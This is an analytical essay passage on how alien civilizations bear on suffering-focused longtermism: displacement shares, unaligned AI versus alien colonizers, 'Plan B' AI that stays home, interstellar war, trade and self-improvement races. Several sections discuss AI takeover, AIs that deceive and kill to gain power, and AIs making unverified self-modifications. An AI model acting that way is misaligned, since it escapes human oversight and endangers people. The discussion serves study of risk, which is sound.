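*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* discusses the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, the idea that Earth would use space about as well as other civilizations. The simplest argument for it is the mediocrity principle. If we have no information that distinguishes us from other civilizations, we should assume we are typical.

Supporters of the hypothesis add that we are very bad at predicting how a young civilization's traits will affect what its descendants do with galaxies, so even a clear difference today should change our expectations only a little. Suppose we learned that humans were kinder than 80% of civilizations at our stage, but that kindness at this stage had a correlation of only 0.1 with how descendants eventually treat suffering. If both traits follow a bell curve, we should expect our descendants to be at about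 the 53rd percentile.

The principle applies only where we lack distinguishing information, and we have some. We know that human minds resemble one another, so the argument about similarity holds even if humans are typical in kindness. Our values also share a history with the human civilization we are judging. "Typical" describes an average over possible futures, so human and alien expansions could be equally bad in expectation even if any particular pair differed enormously.

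Even if the hypothesis is true, expansion from Earth still adds suffering wherever nobody else would have come.

According to a more detailed argument, evolution and history leave little room for variety among the civilizations that matter. In this argument, civilizations count in proportion to the space they will claim, so those that arise late or spread slowly hardly matter. Within each civilization, the relevant individuals are the few who shape its expansion. On Earth these might be the ten people with the most influence over AI if control is centralized, or ten thousand if it is not. To become one of them, an individual has to emerge from a series of contests, most of them dominated by one or a few competitors.

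| Contest between | Likely winners | Why the winners' values could still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistries of life | Life based on carbon and water, which use common elements | Ants and elephants share this chemistry |
| Planets | Rocky planets of moderate size, habitable for billions of years | Earth has both solitary octopuses and social apes |
| Species | Large-brained social animals that live on land and learn from each other | Social animals can be kind to their group and brutal to outsiders |
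| Regions | Places with large early populations, energy and good waterways | Geography affects who gains power more directly than what they value |
| States | States that favour science and economic freedom | The Soviet Union reached orbit first without economic freedom |
| Companies | Firms that sell digital products at scale early | A government could build or seize the decisive AI systems |
| Individuals | Able, ambitious people close to advanced AI | A very small group can have unusual values |

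Most of these contests reward ability, so their results are much better evidence of whether the winners could build a probe than of how they would treat a simulated fish. The descriptions of the winners also come largely from Earth's history, so we should expect Earth's winners to fit them. On another planet, the first species to build rockets might have won for reasons that never applied on Earth.

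The last contest may even make civilizations less alike. Suppose that concern for suffering has a standard deviation of one unit among the people who could end up in charge, and that leaders are drawn independently from this group. Across planets, the average concern of ten thousand leaders would have a standard deviation of about 0.01 units, compared with about 0.32 for ten leaders. The more power a few people hold, the more a civilization's treatment of suffering depends on who they happen to be.

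Convergent evolution is a better reason to expect similar values. Animals that help their relatives, return favours or protect their reputations often do better than those that do not, and this should be true on any planet. Large projects fail if everyone leaves the work to others, so successful societies should also develop norms against cheating. Wars fought with nuclear or biological weapons would tend to eliminate civilizations that cannot cooperate, although supporters of the similarity argument consider this a weaker influence than the other pressures.

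All of this favours treating partners well, because they can return a favour or take revenge. It does not explain concern for beings that can do neither, and humans, who have all the cooperative instincts listed, still built factory farms. Concern for such beings is what would limit suffering in settled space.

The evolutionary argument is stronger for the other half of the comparison. Any animal that evolved needs something to drive it towards food and away from injury. Pain from a sudden threat may need to be stronger than the pleasure of an ordinary meal, since a missed meal is usually survivable and a predator's attack may not be. If that holds generally, evolved aliens would suffer much as we do, and simulations of their ancestors would contain suffering we could recognize. In the table of human and alien futures, a would then be closer to 1, and kindness would matter more.

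### Do the least careful colonizers take the most space?

If some values help civilizations expand, the eventual owners of space could be unlike us even if civilizations start out with the same range of values as ours. For example, two civilizations might both want to fill the galaxies with happy beings, but only one cares about avoiding suffering. If the most efficient software for running mines and shipyards learns through something that may be pain, the careful civilization has to find out whether the software suffers and, if so, use a slower design. The other can start building immediately, so by the time they meet it holds more space than it would have if its neighbour were equally indifferent to suffering.

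If many civilizations compete for space, those that care least about suffering should tend to gain the largest territories. The more weight a civilization gave to preventing suffering, the greater its disadvantage would be. Wanting to create happiness would not be much of a handicap, because a civilization that wants to fill stars with happy minds would also want to reach them quickly. Competition would therefore select against concern for suffering without favouring cruelty, and any resulting suffering would be a by-product.

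A careful civilization could leave some decisions until after it expands, such as which happy minds to create. But it would need to decide beforehand what software will carry out the expansion and how its probes should behave towards rivals, since the harm might be done if it waited. A civilization that worries about suffering also has more to lose if its values drift or someone hijacks its probes, so it has more reason to spend time on safeguards before launch.

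With no rivals in the way, caution would barely reduce the space a civilization could claim, unless that caution made its probes permanently slower. In Finnveden's model, probes stop every 300 million years to regain their speed. If a civilization spent an extra 1,000 years on checks at every stop, it would claim about 0.001% less space, ignoring cosmic expansion. The checks would have to take about 30 million years per stop to reduce the space by 25%. Flying 10% more slowly for the whole journey would reduce it by about 27%.

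Careful civilizations lose a much larger share of space when some of them refuse to expand at all. If 20 civilizations in 100 care strongly about suffering and half of those stay home, only 10 of the 90 that expand will be careful, and they will hold about 11% of the settled space instead of 20%, even if they travel as fast as everyone else. Among humans, people who are concerned about suffering tend to have more doubts about colonizing space. If the same is true elsewhere, selection against careful civilizations probably comes mostly from some of them staying home, and would be weak wherever they decided to expand anyway.

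Within a single civilization, companies and governments competing to build powerful AI may gain or lose a lead in months, so a year spent testing whether software suffers could decide who controls the expansion into space. People who care about suffering could join the leading project and argue for caution, but they would slow it down, and its leaders might push them out or keep only those who did not insist on caution.

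### Whether Earth passes through the same filter

If competition filters aliens in this way, it probably filters us too. Earth's expansion will then reflect the values of whoever wins the contest to launch it, so the kindness of people alive today is the wrong thing to compare with alien values. In the futures where Earth claims most space, those winners may care about suffering no more than their alien counterparts. Tomasik's illustrative case has human colonization doing half as much harm as alien colonization, but the harm from human colonization would then be closer to the alien level.

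A single authority that controlled every launch from Earth could escape the internal competition, because nobody would gain by cutting corners. But Tomasik reports a suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld that the prospect of competition from extraterrestrials could push even such an authority to build more powerful successors before it could verify that they shared its goals. Given the figures for delay, this would probably be a mistake in most cases. The nearest competitors are probably hundreds of millions of years away, so the authority would lose very little space by spending a few thousand years on checking.

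The effect of competition on the comparison depends on which kind of expansion from Earth is meant. If it is the kind Earth is likely to produce, competition makes it more like the others and weakens the case for displacing them. If it is one in which people keep control and continue to care about suffering, Earth has by assumption escaped much of the filter. Many of the colonizers it would displace would not have escaped, because they lost concern for suffering to competition or lost control to an unaligned AI. So even if humans are quite ordinary today, they could be among the more careful colonizers in that future.

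## How does an unaligned AI compare with the colonizers it would shut out?

An unaligned AI that expanded from Earth would keep other colonizers out of the space it settled, unlike most other disasters that could end humanity. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that a rogue AI would probably keep Earth and its surroundings for itself, whereas a biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster would leave aliens free to move in.

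The post's author gives a simplified example. Suppose there is one advanced civilization for every 100 galaxies, and each can reach its own 100 galaxies and those of its neighbours. If an engineered pandemic kills everyone on Earth, a neighbour can still settle the galaxies humans would have settled. If a rogue AI kills everyone, it reaches those galaxies before the neighbours do and fills them with paperclips or something equally worthless. The author thinks the AI would cause the greater loss, because aliens may well share some human values. For example, fun and learning helped our ancestors survive, and might have helped the aliens' ancestors too.

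One reply estimates how much more is lost to an unaligned AI than to extinction by pandemic, using Finnveden's rounded figure of 70% for the share of space that aliens would otherwise colonize. It assumes that aliens would do as much good with space as humans, and that the AI's expansion would be no better or worse than empty space. If human colonization is worth 1, extinction by pandemic leaves 0.7 and the AI leaves 0. Preventing the AI therefore gains 1 and preventing the pandemic gains 0.3, a ratio of about three to one. The ratio is smaller if aliens are worth less than humans or the AI's expansion has some value, and larger if that expansion is bad.

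All this assumes that alien colonization is good. Someone with a suffering-focused view may expect the aliens to bring suffering to those 100 galaxies, and would then prefer a universe of lifeless paperclips. Whether an unaligned AI would leave space so free of suffering is a separate question.

### Which catastrophes leave space open

Another reply to the forum post doubts that AI catastrophes would generally keep aliens out. In the classic scenario, a single superintelligent agent kills everyone and then expands, but even this agent might meet a stronger alien civilization or trade with one. In other published scenarios, it is unclear whether anything would expand. The commenter would not put more than 90% confidence in any particular feature of the world after an AI catastrophe, because nobody has yet built an AI that could cause one.

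A third commenter expects far fewer AIs to be capable of colonizing space than of ending human civilization. Riché's reasons for setting the chance that an unaligned AI expands at only 0.5 point the same way. "Unaligned AI" therefore covers several outcomes that differ in who gets the space:

| What happens on Earth | Who settles the space Earth could have claimed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic or nuclear war kills everyone | Aliens or a later species on Earth, up to the displaced share | V·f·u_A |
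| An AI kills everyone and then breaks down | The same | V·f·u_A |
| An AI kills everyone and keeps running on Earth | Aliens only, if the AI prevents a later species from arising | V·f·u_A, with a lower f |
| An AI kills everyone and expands | The AI | V·u_U |

The AI's own treatment of space makes much difference only in the last row. In the other three rows, the long-term result is almost the same as after a pandemic, although people alive at the time might experience it very differently.

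### What would make the AI worse than aliens, or better

Like any expansion from Earth, an unaligned AI's expansion reduces suffering only if it causes less than f times as much harm per unit of space as the aliens would. Finnveden estimates f at 64%, so an AI only slightly less harmful than the aliens would not reduce suffering.

Even a paperclip maximizer would need science and labour. Tomasik points out that its science might include laboratory experiments on sentient creatures, and that the robots in its mines and factories and the artificial engineers who designed them might be able to feel. A paperclip maximizer that was not generally intelligent would not cause these harms, but Tomasik doubts that it could drive humans extinct.

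Almost all of this would also be true of aliens, who would need mines and scientists too. The difference in suffering depends on what each colonizer does beyond this necessary work, and on how much effort it makes to avoid hurting its workers.

An AI that rules alone may lack the cooperative instincts that evolution tends to produce, and it needs nobody's help. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* argues that such an AI could build workers that feel pain because pain was the most efficient way to direct them. The conclusion depends on what suffering requires, since fewer of the AI's programs would suffer if it takes a particular kind of self-model than if simple learning algorithms are enough.

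On the other hand, an AI that only wanted paperclips would have no reason to make minds for their own sake. It would not recreate its ancestors' history for entertainment or keep prisoners alive to punish them, as evolved colonizers might. Tomasik also thinks that AIs designed to minimize something, such as cancer or death, might cause less suffering than an aligned AI. But Anthony DiGiovanni, in a 2021 passage that *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes, suspects that beings whose values have nothing to do with ours might not create much less of what we abhor, because terrible things are simpler to make than wonderful ones.

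The worst cases may be AIs whose goals are close to ours but wrong in some important way. An AI that cared only about keeping humans alive might keep trillions of them alive in misery, while a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to keep any alive. Keeping them unconscious might take fewer resources, so even this case might not involve much suffering. Still, an AI whose goal involves living beings has more ways to do harm on a vast scale than one whose goal involves only paperclips. William MacAskill, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, notes that an AI that promotes suffering is much worse than one that promotes something worthless.

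### Is the paperclip maximizer the right picture?

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that many people judge unaligned AI by a stereotype, with the paperclip maximizer as the usual example. They imagine that an AI would have alien or random preferences unless people made extraordinary efforts to align it. The author ran a Twitter poll and concluded that this stereotype probably explains much of why effective altruists expect so little value from an unaligned AI's future.

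AIs that learn from human writing might resemble us more than any alien would. But this comparison covers only AIs that have taken over against their makers' wishes. Their developers presumably tried to train them not to do this, so the training must have failed at something important. An AI willing to deceive and kill to gain power is also less likely to be gentle than a typical AI with the same training. Even a close resemblance to humans could make the suffering worse if it led the AI to build minds more like ours.

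The same post quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. Christiano disagrees that we should welcome whatever our AI descendants choose to do. He thinks AIs could turn out like children, but also like automated corporations that spread through space maximizing some strange descendant of profit. He roughly guessed that an unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing at alignment, though he could imagine further thought moving this to zero or above 90%.

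We can extend that guess, which compares the AI with humans, to the colonizers the AI would displace. We assign human-guided expansion a value of 1 per unit of space, empty space 0, and the unaligned AI 0.25. If aliens would otherwise colonize 64% of the space the AI takes, its expansion is better than none only when they would achieve less than 39% of what humans would (0.25/0.64). If the share is 84%, they would have to achieve less than 30%. So even a fairly hopeful view of unaligned AI does not imply that it would use space better than the alternative. The calculation is also of little use to someone who gives priority to suffering, since a future with a net value of 0.25 could contain a great deal of it.

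Christiano considers a deliberately impractical way to build an AI, which is to simulate evolution until it produces a civilization and then give that civilization control. If the simulation were realistic, its inhabitants would resemble a random alien species, and u_U would be about equal to u_A. Tomasik mentions the suggestion of giving an AI from Earth the values of alien civilizations, which would have a similar result. In both cases, a suffering-focused person should still prefer that the AI not colonize space, because it would cause about as much suffering as aliens would in the space they would have taken, and would also fill the space they would have left empty.

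A very low opinion of AI does not necessarily make the gap large either. The LessWrong commenter discussed earlier gave aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and AIs almost none. Suppose nice aliens cause no suffering and the other 95% behave exactly like the AI. Aliens would then cause, on average, 95% as much suffering per unit of space as the AI. If the AI causes 1 unit of suffering per unit of space and the displaced share is 64%, aliens would have caused about 0.61 units anyway, so the AI's expansion adds 0.39. Of this, 0.36 comes from filling space that would have stayed empty and only 0.03 from displacing aliens.

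### When aliens lose control of their own AIs

As in Tomasik's last calculation, aliens may fail at alignment too, and their unaligned AIs would then do some of the colonizing. So u_A is an average over space that aliens control and space that their runaway AIs control. Suppose that unaligned AIs are equally harmful whichever planet they come from, and that they hold a fraction q of the space that others would settle. If u_N is the value per unit of space that aliens themselves control, then

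u_A = (1 − q)·u_N + q·u_U.

The gap between Earth's AI and the colonizers it displaces is therefore (1 − q)(u_U − u_N), where q is the share of alien space held by unaligned AIs. If that share is half, the gap is half as large as the gap between Earth's AI and the aliens themselves.

This matters most to someone who hopes that an unaligned AI would be the lesser evil. Suppose that it causes 0.5 units of suffering per unit of space, and that aliens in control of their own expansion cause 1. The last two columns show the net effect of the AI's expansion. A plus sign means less suffering than if nothing had expanded from Earth.

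| Alien space under unaligned AIs (q) | u_A | f = 0.64 | f = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | +0.14 | +0.34 |
| 50% | −0.75 | −0.02 | +0.13 |
| 90% | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

As q rises, more of the colonizers that Earth's AI displaces are AIs like itself, so there is less to gain from keeping them out. If q is 100% and unaligned AIs do any harm, the expansion always adds suffering, because its only effect is to fill space that would have stayed empty.

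The fraction q is a share of space, so it can differ from the share of civilizations that lose control of their AI. If half of civilizations lose control but only half of the resulting AIs expand, unaligned AIs will hold a third of the settled space. This assumes that all the other civilizations expand and that every colonizer claims the same volume.

Earth's own failure would also be evidence about q. Suppose we think it equally likely that alignment is easy, so that 10% of civilizations fail, or hard, so that 90% do. Before we know Earth's outcome, we should expect half of all civilizations to fail. If Earth then loses control of its AI, the probability that alignment is hard rises to 90%, and the expected proportion of failures rises to 82%. So if an unaligned AI expands from Earth, the colonizers it shuts out are more likely to be unaligned AIs too. The update would be smaller if Earth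 failed for a local reason, such as an unusually reckless race between two countries.

A reply to the forum post points out that we see no sign of a superintelligence colonizing space, just as we see no sign of aliens. An alien-built AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded would be about as visible as they would have been, so such disasters cannot by themselves explain why nobody has arrived. They could explain it if the AIs usually stayed home or broke down, but then the displaced share would be lower.

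### Plan B: an AI that stays home

If an unaligned AI would be worse than the colonizers it displaced, one response is to make it less likely to expand. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* calls this "Plan B" AI safety. Developers would give early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space, to override the usual reasons for wanting more resources. The preference would be corrigible, meaning that people could change it later, and they would remove it if alignment succeeded. If alignment failed, the AI might at least stay near Earth.

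Keeping an AI home changes the value of the space from V·u_U to V·f·u_A, so Plan B reduces suffering only when u_U is worse than f·u_A. The table shows how much suffering Plan B prevents per unit of space if it works, with aliens causing 1 unit. Negative numbers mean it adds suffering.

| Suffering the AI would cause | f = 0 | f = 0.64 | f = 0.84 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
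| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.44 | −0.64 | −0.80 |

A programme that lowered the chance of expansion by ten percentage points would achieve a tenth of these amounts.

Riché's case for Plan B is almost the reverse of this one. He assumes that an unaligned AI's expansion is worth nothing and that alien colonization is good on average, so the AI does harm only by taking resources from aliens. In the optimistic scenario described earlier, keeping an unaligned AI home gains 0.5, half the value of an aligned expansion. If nobody else were coming, it would gain nothing. For a suffering-focused person, Plan B is most valuable when nobody else is coming, and it becomes less valuable as the displaced share grows. The two groups could support the same training for opposite reasons, but evidence that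 the universe is crowded would strengthen Riché's case and weaken the suffering-focused one.

A small chance of a terrible AI could outweigh a large chance of a mild one. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of causing 0.5 units of suffering and a 20% chance of causing 10, while aliens would cause 1. At f = 0.64, Plan B would probably do slight harm, but on average it would prevent about 1.8 units. This figure assumes that aliens carry no similar risk of extreme suffering. If their expansions carried the same risks as the AI's, the average benefit would fall to about 0.9 units, even though there would be more suffering overall.

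### Would it work, and what would it leave behind?

Plan B has to work on an AI whose training has already failed in other ways. If developers could not stop it from seizing power, it is unclear why the preference against expansion they tried to give it would survive. An AI could reject human control and still dislike expansion, but almost any other goal would give it a reason to abandon that preference, because expanding would provide useful resources.

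The preference would also have to hold in every AI that could launch a probe. If five independent AI systems shared power after a takeover, and each had a 50% chance of keeping the preference, there would be only about a 3% chance that none would expand. The preference would have to last, too. With a 1% chance of losing it every 100 million years, an AI would have about a 40% chance of losing it within 5 billion years, though by then it could reach much less space.

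A suffering-focused developer who could reliably shape an unaligned AI's preferences might do better to give it an aversion to creating suffering than a preference for staying home. Suppose that the AI and the aliens would each cause 1 unit of suffering per unit of space, and that aliens would colonize 64% of the AI's space if it stayed home. Keeping the AI home would then leave 0.64 units of suffering per unit of space. An AI that expanded but caused 36% less suffering would leave the same amount, and one that caused no suffering would leave none, because it would also keep the aliens out. But an aversion to suffering is probably harder to specify than a preference for staying home, since nobody knows which computations involve suffering. A botched attempt might also produce an AI with flawed goals about feeling minds.

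Another objection to leaving space to unknown colonizers is that we have some chance of learning how an AI built on Earth works before it takes over, but none of learning how aliens would treat a simulated animal. This does not make aliens worse on average, but it means that our estimate of u_A will probably never improve much, while our estimate of u_U might. Training every AI system to stay home on the basis of today's guesses would therefore be risky. People could remove the preference for staying home from a corrigible AI while they were still in control, but not after it had escaped, even if it turned out that the AI would have been the gentler colonizer.

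One commenter on the forum post gives a reason to protect aliens' access to space even if their values are not close to ours. The reasoning relies on the kind of correlation between distant decision-makers that Oesterheld describes. If we work harder to prevent disasters that take resources from other value systems, this is evidence that agents elsewhere are doing the same, including in places where the civilization that would lose out shares our values. A suffering-focused person might then support Plan B even where the table shows a small loss, such as 0.14 when the AI would cause half as much suffering as aliens and f is 0.64. The gains from cooperation elsewhere would have to exceed that loss, and nobody has measured the correlation they depend on.

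## What happens to suffering when expanding civilizations meet?

The net-effect formula assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. Finnveden notes that without this assumption, civilizations might fight over the space they can both reach, or trade and cooperate. Either could change the amount of suffering in space, including space that Earth never claims.

### How much extra contact Earth would cause

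In Finnveden's base case, Earth's probes arrive first in about 4.7% of the space they could reach. Other civilizations would later reach 64% of that 4.7% and might try to take it. In the other 95% of reachable space, another civilization is already there, and Earth's future rulers might want to fight or trade with it.

Two or more other civilizations would reach most of the space that both Earth and others would reach, even if Earth did not colonize space. Finnveden therefore measured the part that only one civilization would reach without Earth. This part is about 1.7% of the space within Earth's reach, or 36% as much as Earth would reach first. It is the relevant figure for someone who thinks conflict would be terrible whoever was fighting.

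We can add it to the net-effect formula. Let κ be the value that contact adds to each unit of this space, which is negative if contact causes suffering. With Finnveden's numbers, the net effect becomes

V(u_i − f·u_A + 0.36·κ).

In the worked example, an aligned AI caused 0.5 units of suffering per unit of space and other colonizers caused 1, so the AI's expansion reduced suffering by 0.14 at f = 0.64. That gain disappears if contact causes 0.39 units of suffering per unit of space, which is less than the 0.5 the AI's colonization would cause there. The calculation leaves out any effect of adding a third civilization where two would already have met.

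The gain also shrinks if Earth cannot hold what it reaches. Latecomers might seize some of the space they contest with Earth and then treat it as they would have anyway. If they did this to more than 44% of that space, Earth's expansion would no longer reduce suffering, not counting any suffering from the fighting. But Earth might also seize space from others, and it arrives second in about twenty times as much space as it claims first. If attackers usually won, a kind civilization could gain more space than it lost.

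### War, preparation and threats

A war between civilizations could kill or injure huge numbers of beings, but preparing for one might cause more suffering than fighting it. Tomasik points out that rival AIs might simulate enormous numbers of battles to plan their strategy. Some game-playing programs already choose a move by playing out many possible continuations. An AI that feared an attack would need accurate simulations, perhaps detailed enough for the simulated fighters to suffer, so it could cause suffering even if the attack never came.

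Threats could be worse, because they might involve creating suffering deliberately. A civilization that wanted a neighbour's galaxies could threaten to make vast numbers of miserable minds unless the neighbour gave them up. This would work only if the neighbour cared about those minds, so compassion would make a civilization a more attractive target. The suffering would occur if the neighbour refused and the threatening civilization followed through to protect its reputation. A civilization that knew its neighbours would never give in would have no reason to threaten them.

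Phil Torres argues that colonizing space would lead to war. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) describes the argument, which draws on international relations theory and concludes that the longer we delay colonization, the better. According to Finnveden, Torres thinks most civilizations will want to attack their neighbours to keep them from attacking first. These wars could happen without aliens, because Torres expects Earth's descendants to split into many species with different cultures and no common authority.

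If Torres is right about Earth's descendants, however, the same should happen to the descendants of other civilizations. If such wars add w units of suffering to each unit of settled space, whoever settles it, Earth's expansion adds w per unit but also prevents f·w by keeping others out. Its net contribution is (1 − f)·w, or 36% of the suffering from these wars at Finnveden's estimate of f. Torres's argument is therefore strongest if there are no other civilizations, because f is then zero.

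In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Ćirković makes the related objection that if space is as violent as Torres thinks, staying at home leaves humanity an easy target for any aliens who do expand. Ćirković also says that people worried about extreme suffering should oppose leaving space to aliens, since nobody can guarantee that aliens would inflict less of it than humans. However, there is also no guarantee that they would inflict more.

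### Does attack or defence have the advantage?

Civilizations have less reason to strike first if attacks usually fail or gain nothing. Finnveden contrasts Torres's view with a suggestion by Anders Sandberg that future technology might allow a perfect scorched-earth strategy, in which a defender could always destroy whatever an invader wanted. That would remove the incentive to invade.

Ćirković agrees that defenders could destroy most of what was worth taking, and adds that they would have better information and could concentrate their forces more easily. Attackers would have to send everything they needed across interstellar distances. They would also have little reason to attack, because even if a galaxy's inhabitants had colonized 99% of its stars, billions would remain undefended. He makes an exception for large gaps in technology, which he considers possible between humans and aliens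 but unlikely between two human factions.

He also doubts that anyone could build the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres mentions. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. Even with a way to release that energy, it would take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the enemy plenty of time to prepare.

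An attacker could target a single planet instead of a whole galaxy. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* considers the best case for an attacker, a civilization that controls the energy of an entire galaxy and fires synchronized lasers from all over it at one planet in a neighbouring galaxy. The lasers might deliver 10^35 watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, which they would supply in about a thousandth of a second. Nobody knows whether a civilization could coordinate such a weapon, but 80,000 Hours knows of no engineering constraint that clearly rules it out.

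Distance would still help the defender. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, would see us as we were 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Planets are fairly predictable targets over such periods, but defenders could live in many small habitats and keep moving them.

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) compares two galaxies whose civilizations have both reached the limits of technology. It concludes that an attacker would have to spend far more mass and energy than the defender if the two are equally capable and equally paranoid and nothing can travel faster than light. Civilizations that meet after hundreds of millions of years of development seem more likely than not to have both reached those limits. But all of these arguments extrapolate from known physics, and a single unexpected weapon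 could overturn them.

If defending territory is easier than attacking it, it is more reasonable to assume that the first civilization to arrive keeps the space. But a defensive advantage would also protect cruel civilizations from intervention by kinder neighbours, and it would do little to prevent threats. A civilization could threaten to create suffering minds in its own territory, where its victim's defences would be useless.

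### A war in which the winner takes all

In his report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Cook models how the possibility of war affects decisions made now. With probability p, all civilizations leave each other alone. Otherwise they fight, and each has a chance of winning proportional to its territory. The winner gets all the space it could have reached without rivals, and the others lose everything.

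Suppose that a civilization would hold A units of space in peacetime, that all civilizations together would hold T, and that it would hold M if it were alone. It can then expect

p·A + (1 − p)·(A/T)·M.

For example, suppose ten equal civilizations hold 1 unit each, and any of them could have reached 5 alone. In peacetime, each can expect 1 unit. In a war, each has a one in ten chance of getting 5 units, so it can expect only 0.5. A civilization with no rivals would get 5. Cook concludes that total utilitarians who consider war likely enough should act as if nobody else were coming, since Earth's choices would matter less in a universe with many civilizations. For them, the displaced share would be lower than the 84% that Riché derived from Cook's results.

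The model measures resources rather than suffering. Cook calls it a toy example and does not estimate p. In the example above, civilizations fill 10 units of space in peacetime and 5 after a war. If every colonizer does harm, the same arithmetic would imply that war halves suffering, but only because it leaves out suffering during the war, in simulated battles and from threats. If that suffering were large, a suffering-focused person might instead give crowded worlds more weight, because only those worlds would offer any chance to prevent such conflicts.

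### Paying others to cause less suffering

As an example of cooperation, Finnveden describes a neighbouring civilization that experiments on minds without caring whether they suffer. Earth's civilization could pay it to use some future equivalent of anaesthesia.

Suppose the neighbour holds 100 galaxies and its experiments cause 1 unit of suffering in each. An anaesthetic would prevent 90% of this suffering but slow the work, which would be as bad for the neighbour as losing the output of two galaxies. A compassionate civilization would be willing to give up the output of ten galaxies to prevent that much suffering. If it gives the neighbour the output of between two and ten galaxies in exchange for using the anaesthetic, both sides are better off and suffering falls from 100 units to 10. If the compassionate civilization itself caused 0.5 units of suffering per galaxy, it would have to settle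 180 galaxies that its neighbour would otherwise have settled to prevent as much suffering.

Tomasik gives a general reason to expect such bargains. Any two civilizations should be able to gain from trade if each values extra control less the more it already has. A civilization with thousands of galaxies might then care little about giving up a bit of efficiency.

Several things could go wrong with the deal. Shipping resources between galaxies takes millions of years, and it may be hard to check from that distance that the neighbour is using the anaesthetic. The neighbour might also use the resources for more experiments. If it received the output of five galaxies and used all of it for experiments without the anaesthetic, it would add back about 5 of the 90 units. More seriously, the deal gives the neighbour a reason to extort resources by starting cruel experiments it would not otherwise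 have run, or by pretending that it was about to.

Trade could matter more than displacement because it also affects space that Earth does not claim. In Finnveden's base case, the space that other civilizations reach before Earth is about twenty times the space that Earth claims first. If those civilizations cause 1 unit of suffering per unit of space, reducing it by 1% would prevent about 0.2 units for each unit of space that Earth claims, more than the 0.14-unit reduction that the aligned AI achieved by displacement. But if Earth's presence increased suffering there by 1%, perhaps because of threats from others, the added suffering of about 0.2 units would more than cancel that reduction.

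Cook also models trade for average utilitarians, who judge a future by its average welfare. A civilization spends resources that could have improved some number of lives at home, and in return another civilization improves x times as many. Trades with x above 1 are worth making. Cook assumes the share of trades returning more than x is e^(−kx), so a smaller k means high-return trades are more common.

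| k | Trades returning more than they cost | Trades returning more than twice their cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |

If trade is profitable enough, average utilitarians should act as if other civilizations are coming, whereas under Cook's other results they should act as if we are probably alone. But there is no evidence about the value of k. Cook also assumes that the other civilizations do not use their gains to change how many beings exist or how well those beings live. In the anaesthetic example, this would rule out the neighbour spending its payment on more experiments.

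### Rescuing wild animals on other planets

Alien wild animals could not negotiate for themselves, but Pearce's cosmic rescue missions might reach them. On his website, HedWeb, he estimates that self-reproducing probes would need millions or perhaps tens of millions of years to cover our galaxy alone, and he admits that no human society could organize such a project today. He still thinks the case for these missions follows from an ordinary moral principle. We would save a drowning child without knowing what the child might grow up to do, and he sees no reason distance should change the duty to help.

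Pearce's account is relevant to all three of Tomasik's doubts about the missions. He largely accepts the first, that there may be no alien animals to rescue. He thinks our failure to detect aliens probably means that no advanced civilization is near us, though less advanced life could still be suffering undetected.

The second question is whether aliens would suffer as Earth's animals do. Tomasik expects most alien life to resemble bacteria or plants. Pearce argues that early life elsewhere is probably also based on carbon and water, and that pain and pleasure would be an efficient way to guide its behaviour once it developed nervous systems. If so, similar genetic changes could relieve suffering on many planets.

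The third doubt is whether humanity would support the missions. Tomasik expects that even people with no environmental objection would not devote the energy to them unless they also wanted to mine the planets. Pearce replies that inaction can also be culpable, but this moral argument does not show that anyone would provide the resources. In *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions* (2025), he calls human spaceflight on this scale unrealistic and says only AI could do the job. But he also believes digital computers cannot be conscious, so he asks how machines that feel nothing would recognize suffering. He considers whether rescuers should "retire" alien ecosystems or reprogram them, and thinks retirement would be politically unacceptable.

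Even if every rescue succeeded, Tomasik's argument about energy would still apply. A civilization that captured a tenth of its star's light would have at least a hundred million times as much energy as the ecosystem of an Earth-like planet. Even if it ended all the suffering in that ecosystem, it would cause more than it prevented unless its computations caused less than a hundred-millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the ecosystem had.

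Comparing a settled star with an untouched one assumes that no one else would have settled it. If others would have, they would probably have captured its light too, and the comparison again depends on who would cause less suffering. Rescue missions from Earth would also need other civilizations' permission to enter their territory. Where defence has the advantage over attack, Earth could help the animals there only by persuading or paying their rulers.

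### Competition and the loss of values

A kind civilization might lose its kindness while trying to keep up with its neighbours. For example, Oesterheld suggests that competition with aliens might push an AI to build successors it could not verify.

Oesterheld's *Self-improvement races*, a Center on Long-Term Risk post, explains why checking changes to itself would slow an AI down. There are more changes that would probably work than changes an AI can prove safe, so an AI willing to take risks has more ways to improve. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it pursues a given goal. A less cautious rival might overtake an AI that made only the changes it could verify.

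Suppose an AI causes 0.5 units of suffering per unit of space if it keeps its goals and 1 unit if it loses them, and its rival always causes 1 unit. A risky upgrade gives the AI a 40% chance of losing its goals. The AI has a 30% chance of beating its rival if both are careful or both take the risk, 60% if only the AI takes it and 10% if only the rival does. The table shows the expected suffering per unit of contested space.

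| | Rival is careful | Rival takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI is careful | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| AI takes the risk | 0.82 | 0.91 |

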